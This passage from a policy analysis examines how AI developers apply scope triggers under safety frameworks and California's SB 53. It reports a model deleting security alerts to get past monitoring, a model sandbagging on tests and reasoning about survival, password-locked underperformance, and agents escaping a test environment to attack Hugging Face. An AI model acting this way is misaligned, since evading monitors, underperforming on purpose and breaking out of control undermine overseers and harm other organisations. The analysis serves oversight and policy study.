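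The limit was lenient, since a model could lie in almost half of the cases and still pass. Grok 4.1 Thinking, a later xAI model, scored 49%. (Gallagher calls this an "honesty rate", but the comparison with the limit makes sense only if it is a lying rate.) On a test with 1,000 questions, the standard error at that score is about 1.6 percentage points, so 49% is too close to 50% to be confident that the true rate is under 50%.

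In August 2025, xAI's framework was voluntary, and no regulator could fine the company for ignoring it. Four months later, California made the largest developers subject to fines for ignoring their own frameworks.

### What SB 53 covers

SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier AI Act, took effect in January 2026. It defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The count includes the original training run and later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning, so a developer can't take a large model out of scope by calling a new version an update.

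Every frontier developer must publish the transparency reports on new and "substantially modified" models, according to the law firm O'Melveny. The reports cover matters such as a model's capabilities and intended uses. Large developers, which the Act defines as those with annual revenue above $500 million, must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments in the reports. They must regularly send California's Office of Emergency Services assessments of the risks from using their models internally.

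The developer initially decides whether the rule covers a release, often without publishing how much computation it used. No regulator has to confirm that figure before the release, and the state can challenge the decision only afterwards.

The Act does not define "substantially modified", but it requires large developers to describe in their frameworks how they decide when a model has changed enough to need a new report. Google's two conditions for reassessing a model are an example of such a description.

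OpenAI doesn't use the phrase "substantially modified" in its Frontier Governance Framework, the policy it wrote to comply with the Act. The closest passage describes "light touch evaluations", which OpenAI may run "from time to time" to decide whether a model needs more safeguards or an updated report. It may do so, for example, when it releases an updated model or has reason to believe that a model's risks have materially changed. The passage doesn't specify how much change would count as substantial.

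OpenAI is more specific about models covered by European law. It decides every six months whether to update its report on its most capable models, and considers an update unnecessary in any of these cases:

- The model's capabilities have not materially changed since the last update.
- OpenAI plans to release a more capable model in less than a month.
- The model counts as "similarly safe or safer" under the EU's Code of Practice.

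### The duty to follow one's own rules

SB 53 also makes a developer's promises enforceable by requiring large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and comply with it. A catastrophe is a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage. The Act prohibits materially misleading statements about compliance, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith.

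The developer still writes most of the rules. Tyler Johnston, the founder of the Midas Project, told Fortune that companies must follow their rules, but "it's totally up to them to choose what the rules are" (Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*). Developers can also change their frameworks, but they must publish material changes and their reasons within 30 days.

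This arrangement gives companies a reason to make vague promises, because precise ones are easier to break. Gallagher's example is Anthropic, which published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for legal purposes just before the Act took effect, instead of submitting its more detailed Responsible Scaling Policy. By Gallagher's account, the legal document defines risk tiers but doesn't tie any binding safeguards to them. This assessment comes from a group that campaigns for stricter rules, but the incentive is real, because a company that puts its most demanding promises in its legal framework takes on more legal risk than a competitor that keeps them elsewhere.

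The Attorney General can seek up to $1 million per violation. Steptoe's *California is instituting new compliance obligations under the first AI safety act* lists examples of violations, including failing to publish a framework, make the required disclosures or report a critical safety incident. Whistleblowers can sue over retaliation, but a watchdog group can't sue a developer for breaking its framework, so it has to persuade the Attorney General to act.

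### GPT-5.3-Codex and the missing safeguards

The first public test of the duty to follow one's own framework came within weeks, after OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, on February 5, 2026. Unlike GPT-4.1, it had a detailed system card. People disagreed about which safeguards the assessment result required, but nobody disputed that the model needed an assessment.

In OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the company treated a model as High in cybersecurity for the first time. It had no definitive evidence that the model reached the threshold. But the model was the first to pass OpenAI's alert thresholds on all three of its main tests, so the company could not rule it out:

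- On professional-level hacking challenges, it matched its predecessor, GPT-5.2-Codex.
- On CVE-Bench, which tests whether a model can consistently find and exploit flaws in real web applications, it scored 90%, up from 87%.
- It completed 12 of 15 simulated network attacks, up from 8.

The network attacks showed the clearest improvement. In one exercise, the model set off so many security alerts that it was blocked from finishing. It then found a key in a log file, used it to get into the system that stored the alerts, deleted them and completed the task. OpenAI had left the key exposed by mistake. After OpenAI fixed this, the model kept trying similar methods without success. This shows some skill at getting around monitoring, but it isn't evidence that the model would turn against its developer, because it had been told to attack the network.

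OpenAI introduced safeguards against misuse, including monitoring conversations and checking the identity of people who often use the model for high-risk security work. The dispute concerned other safeguards, which protect against a misaligned model during large-scale use inside the company. Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has* (2026) describes them as a way to catch a model that deceives people, hides its abilities or otherwise works against its developers' intentions.

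The Midas Project argued that the High cybersecurity rating was enough to require these safeguards under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, and that the company did not seem to have put them in place. It said this could be illegal under SB 53.

OpenAI answered that the framework required them only when High cyber capability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently over long periods. It believed GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this ability. A spokesperson said the model had gone through the company's full testing and governance process and OpenAI was "confident" it had complied with SB 53 (Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*).

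### Whether the wording was ambiguous

In a note in the system card, OpenAI wrote that it had "recently realized" that the rule's wording was ambiguous. It could suggest that any internal deployment of a model rated High in cybersecurity needed the safeguards, however autonomous the model was. OpenAI promised to make its intended meaning "more explicit" in future versions.

Several outsiders thought even this was too generous. Nathan Calvin of Encode wrote, "it doesn’t look ambiguous to me", and suggested that OpenAI was claiming ambiguity rather than admitting it had neither followed the plan nor updated it before the release. Gallagher reports that Mowshowitz and Adler also concluded that the wording was clear.

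The rule's purpose supports OpenAI's position better than the wording does. The safeguards are meant to stop a model from copying itself out of the company or sabotaging research. A model that hacks well but loses track of a plan after an hour is unlikely to manage either, so it makes sense to require both hacking skill and the ability to follow a long plan before imposing burdensome controls. OpenAI could reasonably have written the rule that way from the start.

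However, OpenAI published this interpretation in the same document that announced the model. The Midas Project argued that even if the rule was unclear, OpenAI should have clarified it before the release. This seems right, because a company that discovers an ambiguity while deciding whether its own product complies has an obvious reason to prefer the less demanding reading, even if it is acting in good faith. The critics also have the stronger argument about the text, since OpenAI itself said the wording could support the stricter reading.

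### Whether the model lacked long-range autonomy

Even on OpenAI's reading, the exemption depended on the model's long-range autonomy. OpenAI wrote in the system card that it had no robust tests or thresholds for this. It relied on substitutes, such as a benchmark of command-line tasks, and on the judgment of its own experts, including the Safety Advisory Group.

Some of the results in the card support OpenAI's position. Irregular, a security company, tested GPT-5.3-Codex on CyScenarioBench, where a model has to plan an attack in several stages and recover when something goes wrong. GPT-5.3-Codex solved none of the challenges. On Irregular's other exercises, it sometimes gave up or asked for hints, despite instructions not to.

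Other evidence suggests the opposite. OpenAI advertised the model for "long-running tasks" and wrote that its performance on the network attacks suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy". The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation found that the model was still making progress on difficult security work after tens of hours and more than 50 million tokens. Human experts were involved in that testing, so it may not show how well the model works alone. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model already led benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously.

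OpenAI applied different standards of proof to cybersecurity and long-range autonomy. It treated the model as High in cybersecurity because it could not rule out that the model had reached the threshold, but it skipped the safeguards for long-range autonomy because it did "not yet have evidence" that the model had that ability. Had it applied the cybersecurity standard to autonomy, its weak autonomy tests would have been a reason to apply the safeguards.

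OpenAI could reply that the model was also unlikely to misbehave. It had monitored its internal use of Codex models for five months and thought the results suggested a low propensity for misalignment. Apollo Research found that covert deception was rare, but in its tests the model sometimes deliberately underperformed on questions about subjects such as biology, and in some cases it reasoned about "optimizing for survival" by avoiding restrictions on its deployment.

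When Apollo explicitly told models to sabotage another model's training, GPT-5.3-Codex averaged 0.88 out of 1 and GPT-5.2 averaged 0.75. Apollo cautioned that such gains may weaken safety arguments that depend on a model being unable to cause harm, and OpenAI partly relied on such an argument to justify skipping the safeguards.

The existing monitoring wouldn't have satisfied the stricter reading. It was asynchronous, so it reviewed a model's actions only after they happened. OpenAI acknowledged that the monitoring therefore couldn't prevent harm well enough to justify a Safeguards Report for internal deployment. So if the Midas Project's reading is correct, OpenAI can't easily argue that it met the requirement in some other way.

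When Nolan asked whether California was investigating, the Attorney General's office would neither confirm nor deny it.

### OpenAI's two frameworks

In May 2026, OpenAI published the Frontier Governance Framework and designated it as the framework that SB 53 requires. The Preparedness Framework, which contains the disputed clause, remained the "foundation" of OpenAI's own approach, including practices that go beyond the law (OpenAI). The February argument probably matters less for later releases, because a promise that appears only in the Preparedness Framework is harder to enforce under SB 53.

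The two documents also cover different models. The Preparedness Framework covers deployments with a plausible chance of reaching a capability threshold, regardless of how much compute was used to train the model. The newer document covers models that meet the definitions in Californian and European law, which rely on compute. It applies to models OpenAI has deployed externally. It covers internal models only "in some cases", when the risk is that a model might get around human oversight.

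The table compares how they treat each risk area.

| Risk area | Preparedness Framework | Frontier Governance Framework |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | High and Critical thresholds | Three tiers, with Tiers 2 and 3 close to High and Critical |
| Biological and chemical weapons | High and Critical thresholds | Three tiers, again with Tiers 2 and 3 close to High and Critical; nuclear and radiological risks still under study |
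| AI self-improvement | High and Critical thresholds | Part of loss of control |
| Other loss of control | No threshold | Three tiers, which OpenAI calls "exploratory" |
| Harmful manipulation | No threshold | No tiers set out |

The loss-of-control tiers describe how capable and evasive a model is. A Tier 2 model performs complex, sustained tasks about as well as a human expert and can reliably evade detection, including by monitors that read its reasoning. A Tier 3 model outperforms the best experts on most complex projects, works alone for long periods, and is stealthy enough that monitoring can't reliably rule out that it is evading human control.

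### The missing risk tiers

In September 2026, the Midas Project accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 at least three times that year. OpenAI had released a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, GPT-5.6 itself in July and GPT-6 Astra in September. According to Forlini, OpenAI had not published a risk tier for any of these releases in any of the four areas.

OpenAI had assessed these models under the Preparedness Framework instead. In *Path to Astra*, published on September 1, OpenAI concluded that Astra was its first model to reach the Critical threshold in cybersecurity. With the right tools and access, Astra could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

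OpenAI didn't state Astra's tier for cyberattacks, but the description of Tier 3 is so close to the Critical threshold that a reader can work out where Astra belongs. The same is true of biological and chemical weapons. Leaving out the labels therefore hid little, though OpenAI should have found them easy to add.

The accusation is weakest for harmful manipulation. OpenAI sets out no tiers for it in the framework, and writes that monitoring after release may address the risk better than testing beforehand. Forlini reports that OpenAI committed to assigning a tier in every category, but in the framework OpenAI writes only that it estimates risks with tiers "where appropriate and practicable".

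Loss of control is more serious, because the Preparedness Framework has no threshold that readers could use as a substitute. Its AI self-improvement category covers only part of the risk, because a model might be bad at AI research and still be good at evading monitors.

OpenAI could again point to its qualified wording and to its description of the tiers as exploratory. But elsewhere in the framework, it states without qualification that it currently estimates the severity and probability of loss-of-control risks. It also says that it reviews the tiers "for each systemic risk category" when deciding whether to accept the remaining risk. It promises to document the results in a model report, which it treats as the transparency report that California requires. The Act requires that report to be public and to summarize the developer's assessment of catastrophic risks, including the risk of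 a model evading control.

The strongest version of the complaint doesn't depend on tier numbers. If OpenAI assessed loss of control for Astra, it should have published a summary of its findings. If it didn't assess this risk, it departed from its own framework. Alignment tests in a system card might count as part of such a summary, but they would need to support a conclusion about how likely and how severe a loss of control would be.

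OpenAI told Fortune that it was "confident" in its compliance, that it shared its findings through system cards and safety frameworks, and that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach. It said the newer framework explains how its practices align with particular legal requirements. That description is hard to reconcile with the newer document, in which OpenAI adopts the tier system as part of its legal framework rather than as a guide to another policy. In these statements, OpenAI did not identify a loss-of-control assessment for the three releases.

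Even if the Attorney General agreed with the Midas Project about all three releases and treated each as one violation, the maximum penalty would be $3 million. Gallagher argues that fines of this size do little to deter a company valued at $730 billion. The embarrassment of an official finding would probably be a stronger deterrent.

### California's lawsuit

By September, California was already investigating OpenAI over a separate incident. In July, AI agents running on experimental OpenAI models had escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to the California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, the attack lasted about two and a half days and involved hundreds of agents. OpenAI says it did not know it had lost control until Hugging Face told it about the attack.

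The incident revived the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex. Fortune reported that some experts again questioned whether OpenAI had properly implemented the safeguards against misalignment for large-scale internal deployment. In February, five months before its agents broke into other organizations' computers, the company had described models sabotaging its research or escaping as a risk to prepare for "ahead of more capable systems".

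The July attack makes the decision to wait for better evidence of autonomy look much less safe, but it doesn't prove that the Midas Project was right about GPT-5.3-Codex. The attack involved different models, and OpenAI could argue that an experiment in a test environment is not a large-scale internal deployment.

In August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law the company had opposed (Constantin, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, 2026). The state had opened a formal investigation into the attack that month, and it served OpenAI with a subpoena at the end of September (California Department of Justice, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026).

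California Attorney General Rob Bonta announced a lawsuit against OpenAI on November 16, according to CyberScoop's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (2026). The suit accuses the company of knowingly developing dangerous models without adequate safeguards and of obstructing the state's investigations. The complaint alleges that OpenAI missed or ignored signs of escaped agents in the weeks before the attack and has since admitted losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing. No court has yet decided whether these allegations are true.

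The allegation that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies" closely resembles the duty in SB 53. But the laws named at the top of the complaint are California's unfair competition law and a public nuisance statute. An unfair competition claim can rest on the violation of another law, so SB 53 could still be relevant. The state could also win on its claims about testing and misleading statements without a court deciding what "in conjunction with" meant or whether OpenAI owed the public a loss-of-control tier for Astra.

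## How scope triggers can be gamed and what has been proposed

In each of the disputes from 2025 and 2026, the developer had a reason why some rule did not require more testing, reporting or protection. The table lists the rule, the reason, and what happened to the test results.

| Release | Trigger or rule at issue | Developer's reason | Tests run | When results appeared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, March 2025 | Release status | It was experimental | Yes, on undisclosed dates | After 34 days |
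| GPT-4.1, April 2025 | The label "frontier" | It was not a frontier model | Unknown for dangerous capabilities | Not published |
| Claude Opus 4.1, August 2025 | A fourfold gain, or six months of improvements | It was an incremental update | Yes, automated tests only | On release day |
| gpt-oss, August 2025 | A plausible chance of reaching a capability threshold | It added little to what open models could do | Yes, including on fine-tuned versions | On release day |
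| Grok Code Fast 1, August 2025 | A limit of 50% on lying in the MASK test | It was designed for coding | An honesty test, which it failed | Undated score of 71.9% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, December 2025 | A material increase in performance | It was less capable than Gemini 3 Pro | None reported for dangerous capabilities | Not published |
| Gemini 3 Deep Think, February 2026 | A material increase in performance | It was a mode of a tested model | Yes, on undisclosed dates | After 7 days |
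| GPT-5.3-Codex, February 2026 | High cybersecurity capability, which triggers safeguards | The safeguards applied only to models with long-range autonomy | Yes | On release day |
| GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra, June to September 2026 | Risk tiers in OpenAI's legal framework | OpenAI reported its findings under its other framework | Yes, but OpenAI identified no loss-of-control assessment | No tiers published |

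Only GPT-4.1 and Gemini 3 Flash had no published dangerous capability results of their own. In most of the other cases, the developer ran tests, and people argued about how thorough they were, how late the results came, or what the results required.

Gaming a scope trigger means choosing a label, comparison, timing or product form to avoid an assessment. A developer can make the same choice in good faith when a rule is vague. For example, Out of Control's *More on SB 53* points out that California's law requires a report on a "substantially modified" model but does not make clear whose modifications count. A developer that publishes no report when an unrelated company alters its model may simply have read the law differently from its critics.

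*Red Teaming AI Policy* (Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian, 2025) uses the legal term "avoision" for conduct that follows the letter of a law, defeats its purpose and makes economic sense for the firm. This definition is easier to apply because it doesn't require proof of the firm's intent. The paper found little documented avoision under the EU's AI Act, which was still new, so most of its examples are hypothetical.

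The later cases provide some evidence that these moves can work, since a developer's choice of label or reference model sometimes meant that a report came late or not at all. But no public evidence establishes that a developer made its choice to avoid or delay a report.

### Labels, previews and modes

The easiest way to game a scope trigger is to relabel the model. GPT-4.1 shows this can work, because OpenAI cited the model's label as its reason for not publishing a system card. xAI also relied on a label when it said its limit on lying did not cover a coding model.

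Yew and colleagues expected something similar under European law, where a provider's duties can pass to a customer who changes a system's intended purpose. This gives providers a reason to be "unimaginative about downstream use cases" when they describe what a system is for.

Preview status can delay a report, as it did for Gemini 2.5 Pro. That case doesn't establish that Google extended the preview to delay the report, and Google published the dangerous capability results seven weeks before general availability. Deliberately prolonging a preview for this purpose is so far only a theoretical possibility.

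The AI Act has a related weakness because it exempts models developed solely for scientific research and development. Yew and colleagues argue that firms could present commercial work as research. They compare this to Japan, which killed about 330 whales a year under a research exemption in international whaling rules.

California's SB 53 makes this harder. Under the law, a developer deploys a model when it makes the model available to a third party for use, according to a bill analysis (California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, 2025). A public preview would seem to count, whatever the developer calls it.

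The February 2026 upgrade to Deep Think shows how a developer can delay a new report by calling a new model a mode. But Google published an evaluation a week later and had probably done much of the work before the release, so the delay is weak evidence that Google was trying to avoid testing.

A company could also improve a system by changing its prompts instead of training the model. Yew and colleagues expect firms that adapt other companies' models to do this, because a firm that changes only the prompts can argue that it hasn't substantially modified the model, even if the new prompts have the same effect as training.

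### Small updates and favorable comparisons

None of the cases shows a developer splitting one advance into several small updates. Claude Opus 4.1 fits this pattern only in that it was a small update below a trigger, and Anthropic tested it anyway. Whether splitting would avoid an assessment depends on which model each update is compared with.

Suppose a rule requires an assessment when a model is at least four times as capable as its reference model on some agreed scale. The developer has assessed the first model in a series, and each later release is twice as capable as the one before it.

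| Release | Capability | Compared with the previous release | Compared with the last assessed model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 1 | Already assessed | Already assessed |
| First | 2 | 2×, no assessment | 2×, no assessment |
| Second | 4 | 2×, no assessment | 4×, assessment |
| Third | 8 | 2×, no assessment | 2×, no assessment |
| Fourth | 16 | 2×, no assessment | 4×, assessment |

If the developer compares each model with the previous release, it never has to do another assessment, even though the tenth release is 1,024 times as capable as the last model the developer assessed. If it instead compares each model with the last one it assessed, every second release triggers an assessment.

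If each release multiplies capability by g and the trigger is a T-fold increase since the last assessment, the next assessment is due at the first release n for which gⁿ ≥ T. Smaller steps delay the assessment but can't prevent it. For example, if T is 4 and each release is 1.5 times as capable as the one before, the developer must assess the fourth release.

Anthropic's old trigger and Google's current framework both use the last fully assessed model as the baseline, which blocks the simplest version of this move. But someone still has to decide what counts as an assessment. Under Anthropic's current policy, a risk analysis in a system card is enough, so a brief analysis might reset the baseline just as a thorough one would.

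Google's handling of its Flash models is consistent with choosing a favorable reference model. Google relied on its assessment of Gemini 3.1 Pro when it released Gemini 3.6 Flash, even though Flash beat Pro on every benchmark Google listed. But Google published those scores and ran extra cybersecurity tests, which it would have had little reason to do if it were trying to hide the gap.

Developers can also choose favorable tests, which Yew and colleagues call "benchmark shopping". An extreme version would be to train a model to do badly on the tests. Yew and colleagues cite research showing that someone can fine-tune a model so that a password controls how well it does on a benchmark. They compare this to Volkswagen's "defeat devices", which reduced its cars' emissions during testing. None of the cases involves anything like this, which would probably be fraud.

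Standards can weaken across the industry when developers measure a model's risk by comparing it with competitors' models. Stelling and colleagues found that several developers do this. SB 53 partly prevents it. Its definition of catastrophic risk excludes information that is already available in substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model (a general-purpose AI model). A developer therefore can't use that exclusion on the grounds that a competitor's chatbot already provides the information.

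### Staying below a compute threshold

No case shows a developer deliberately keeping a model below a compute threshold, but it is technically possible. Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, estimate how much training compute several techniques can save without making a model less capable:

- Reusing an existing model, for example through distillation, can cut the training compute needed by a factor of up to about 10.
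- Expanding a trained model into a larger one can save 20–76%.
- Using 100 to 1,000 times the optimal amount of inference compute can usually cut training compute by a factor of about 100.

On the first estimate, a developer could use 2 × 10²⁵ operations to train a model that would otherwise have needed 2 × 10²⁶. The model would fall below California's threshold of 10²⁶, though it might be as capable as one above it. The figures are rough because Pistillo and Villalobos took them from experiments not designed to measure such savings. They recommend that regulators account for the savings when calculating whether a model crosses a threshold.

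A drop in training compute from one flagship model to the next is not evidence of gaming, because a developer can also use less compute for ordinary technical reasons. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 (but GPT-6 probably won’t)*, OpenAI used less for GPT-5 because it focused on scaling up post-training.

Heim and Koessler's *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) argued that training compute was the most suitable metric for identifying models that deserve further scrutiny. Compute still seems useful as a first filter, since a developer can't change the figure by renaming the model, but it is a worse basis for exempting a model from scrutiny. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) considers monitoring other inputs too, including data and inference compute.

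A May 2024 draft of California's SB 1047 would have covered any model likely to perform as well as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations in 2024. This would have included models that reached this performance with less compute, but developers could have disputed which benchmarks to use. Legislators dropped the clause before passing the bill, which the governor later vetoed.

### Amending the rule

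Developers have changed or reinterpreted a rule several times after it became difficult to follow. Anthropic doubled its testing interval after missing a deadline by three days. Two months after the Deep Think dispute, Google added a second condition for reassessing models. OpenAI announced a narrower reading of its safeguards rule in the system card for the model affected. Each company could defend its change on the merits, so these cases don't establish that any of them meant to avoid an assessment.

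Gallagher quotes a July 2024 prediction by Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht that policies like Anthropic's "can and will easily be discarded once they become inconvenient". They thought investors would not tolerate safety commitments that reduced returns. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, told TIME that the company couldn't make unilateral commitments while competitors were "blazing ahead".

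Developers can also make their rules stricter. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that, after its agents attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI began rewriting the Preparedness Framework and introduced monitoring with a compute overhead of about 20%. Freezing the frameworks would prevent such improvements.

Requiring companies to explain changes to their triggers is a better approach, but SB 53 gives them 30 days to publish a change and the reasons for it. A developer could loosen its trigger, release a model the next day, and explain the change weeks later. One solution would be to apply a looser trigger only to models released after the developer publishes its explanation.

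### How much an exemption costs

Exemptions save money and scarce expert time, but they let some dangerous models through. Suppose developers release 20 models a year and one of them is dangerous, meaning a full assessment would find that it had reached a capability threshold. Suppose also that developers run a quick automated screen on every model, and that it catches 80% of the dangerous ones.

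The screen misses 0.2 dangerous models a year, or one every five years on average. The chance of at least one miss in any five-year period is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%.

The number of full assessments avoided depends on how often the screen flags harmless models. If it also flags a tenth of the 19 harmless models, developers run an average of 2.7 full assessments a year instead of 20. If full assessments never miss a dangerous model, fully assessing every release would catch 0.2 more dangerous models a year and take 17.3 more assessments. That is about 87 extra assessments for each additional dangerous model caught.

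If each assessment cost $1 million, catching one more dangerous model would cost about $87 million. SB 53's threshold for a catastrophe is $1 billion in damage. Counting only money, assessing everything would be worthwhile if a missed model had more than about a 9% chance of causing that much damage. The true figures are unknown, and other plausible assumptions could favor either policy.

Exempting models from the quick screen is much harder to justify. If developers used labels to exempt half of all releases, and dangerous models were as likely to be exempt as harmless ones, the screen would catch only 40% of the dangerous ones. The public would get an undetected dangerous model every 20 months on average, and developers would save only the cost of some cheap automated tests. The screen would miss even more dangerous models if developers tended to exempt the ones they were most worried about.

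If a screen doesn't test some important skill, it could also miss one model after another until someone notices. This is a good reason to fully assess some of the models that pass the screen.

### Requiring developers to publish their reasons

The easiest proposal to carry out is to require developers to publish each scope determination with the reasons for it. A useful statement would cite the clause, name the reference model, give both models' scores, and say who made the decision and when. Anthropic did much of this for Claude Opus 4.1, though it didn't say who made the decision.

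This requirement would make it harder for developers to relabel a model, choose a favorable reference model or describe a new model as a mode of an existing one. Google, for example, would have had to state in writing which model Deep Think ran on, and SB 53 prohibits materially false statements about catastrophic risk. The requirement would do less to stop a developer from amending its rule, though outsiders could more easily see when an amendment changed the outcome.

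SB 53 already requires large developers to define "substantially modified" in their frameworks, but it doesn't appear to require them to explain how they applied that definition to a particular release. If a developer decides that a release doesn't need a report, outsiders may never learn that it made that decision.

SB 53 lets developers redact trade secrets from the documents they publish if they describe and justify the redaction and keep the full text for five years. The same approach could work for scope determinations if developers object that figures such as training compute are commercially sensitive.

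### Assessing by default and at fixed intervals

Another option is to require an assessment for every release unless it meets an exemption on a published list. The EU's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* comes close to this, with its exemptions for "similarly safe or safer" models. It also excuses developers from arranging independent outside evaluations if they can't appoint a suitable evaluator.

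Calling a model "experimental" or a "mode" would not help a developer avoid an assessment under a list like this, because neither term is on it. A developer could still choose a favorable reference model. The exemption for developers that can't find an evaluator is also worrying, because a shortage of evaluators has nothing to do with whether a model is dangerous.

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre proposes combining capability triggers with safety benchmarks for specific risks, such as cyberattacks. This would make it harder to exempt a model from assessment based on a general comparison, but safety benchmarks are still in development.

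Assessment by default is the most expensive proposal if every release needs a full assessment. A cheaper version would require the quick screen for every release and allow exemptions only from the expensive tests with experts and novices.

Fixed testing intervals would limit what a developer could gain by splitting an advance into small updates, extending a preview or calling a new model a mode, because the next assessment would be due anyway. But a developer that made 20 evenly spaced releases a year and ran assessments every six months would put out ten releases between assessments. A dangerous model that passed the screen would be public for about three months on average before the next full assessment, which would be too late if the model were open-weight.

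Shorter intervals reduce this delay, but Anthropic gave up its three-month interval because it led to rushed testing. Fixed intervals are probably most useful for catching what other rules miss.

### Outside review

In July 2026, Illinois became the first US state to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). California had considered requiring audits from 2030, but legislators removed the requirement from SB 53 to address opposition to the bill. They also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

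An auditor with access to internal records could see which model a "mode" ran on, or whether staff had doubts about a reference model. Few developers currently have such an independent check. Stelling and colleagues gave seven of twelve companies a score of zero on whether they involve internal auditors. But an annual audit may take place up to a year after a release, so it would mainly work by deterring developers from gaming the triggers.

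Audits also depend on the rules that auditors apply. Gallagher argues that Anthropic would probably pass an audit against its Frontier Compliance Framework because the company designed it to be easy to pass. She prefers the model used for US financial accounting, in which a nonprofit board writes the standards under a federal regulator's supervision. Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark have proposed a similar system for AI, in which the government would set the goals and licensed private bodies would compete to develop ways of meeting them.

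Dean Ball, an AI policy analyst, objects that AI is changing too fast for policymakers to define the best standards. Gallagher concedes that policymakers probably shouldn't write the technical standards. The objection is weaker for scope rules, because policymakers can decide whether a public preview counts as a release without knowing the latest testing methods.

Experienced reviewers are also in short supply. Yew and colleagues suggest requiring independent risk assessments, but they note that the AI Act recommends limiting outside assessments for now because certifiers lack experience.

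Some outside review is voluntary. In November 2026, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that Apollo Research, METR, Goodfire and Transluce would evaluate its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring. They would work in a secure environment at the company, with procedures for resolving disputes and disclosing conflicts of interest. This could give them much better access than most outside testers get, but the announced subjects don't include how OpenAI decides which releases need an assessment.

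Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models itself, restrict their access to the market, and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (The Next Web, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%...*, 2026). Pistillo and Villalobos explain that the Commission can also decide that a model poses systemic risk, which brings it under the EU AI Act's stricter duties.

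These powers could counter almost every move, because the developer's scope determination is no longer final. But the Commission still has to notice that a release deserves attention, and published determinations would help it do so.

Stricter rules might also delay releases. In introducing a June 2026 report on the subject, GovAI notes that companies have sometimes released frontier models late in the EU and UK or not released them there at all. This suggests that a developer facing a demanding regulator can withhold a model from that market and release it elsewhere, though it doesn't establish that assessment rules caused those decisions.

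### Who can update the definitions

Any fixed number in a scope trigger will become outdated. At the end of 2024, about 20 models appeared to exceed the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ operations, according to Pistillo and Villalobos, and no known model exceeded 10²⁶. The European Commission can change this threshold and add benchmarks without new legislation.

By January 1, 2027, and every year after that, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update three definitions in SB 53, but only the Legislature can change them. An earlier version of the bill would have let the Attorney General adjust the definition of a covered developer, but legislators removed that power. Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) warns that there is no guarantee the thresholds will keep pace with changes in training. Reason Foundation's *California’s AI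 law works by staying narrow* argues that the law's value depends partly on whether the state keeps updating its definition of "frontier".

The Department's annual review could eventually make it harder for developers to stay below the compute threshold. But the review only has to cover the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". It doesn't have to cover "substantially modified", the term that determines whether an updated model needs a report.

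Constantin reports that in August 2026 OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53 to models still in training or evaluation, because the law's disclosure rules had not covered the attack on Hugging Face. One likely reason the attack wasn't covered is that legislators narrowed the bill so that some kinds of incident are reportable only if they cause actual harm. Under the committee's summary, for example, a loss of control counts only if it causes death or injury.

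The change would stop a developer from avoiding the new duties by keeping a model internal. But OpenAI wants the law to cover only conduct that could bypass another organization's security and compromise its confidential information. That scope closely matches the Hugging Face attack but would exclude a model that sabotages its own developer's research.

*Trust but Verify* (November 2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, is a guide to implementing laws like SB 53. Scott Singer and colleagues write that policymakers may entrench ineffective rules if they act too early, or leave the public exposed to serious risks if they wait. They favor trusting companies to design their own practices and disclose the evidence, while government bodies check the companies' claims. They say the choice of which companies to cover is one of the early decisions that will shape how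 California manages risk for years.

This approach works only if the government has reports to check, and a developer that decides a release is out of scope may not produce one. If developers had to publish a short explanation for each exemption, regulators would at least have something to review, even if the decision stayed with the company.

AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) similarly argues for starting with transparency, on the grounds that prescriptive rules can't keep up with changes in AI. This is a good argument against writing particular benchmarks into law, but a weaker one against requiring developers to explain their exemptions, since that duty doesn't depend on any specific test or number.

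The state laws may not last. According to Gallagher, the White House recommended in March 2026 that Congress override state AI laws, without proposing any federal requirement for safety frameworks or independent verification.
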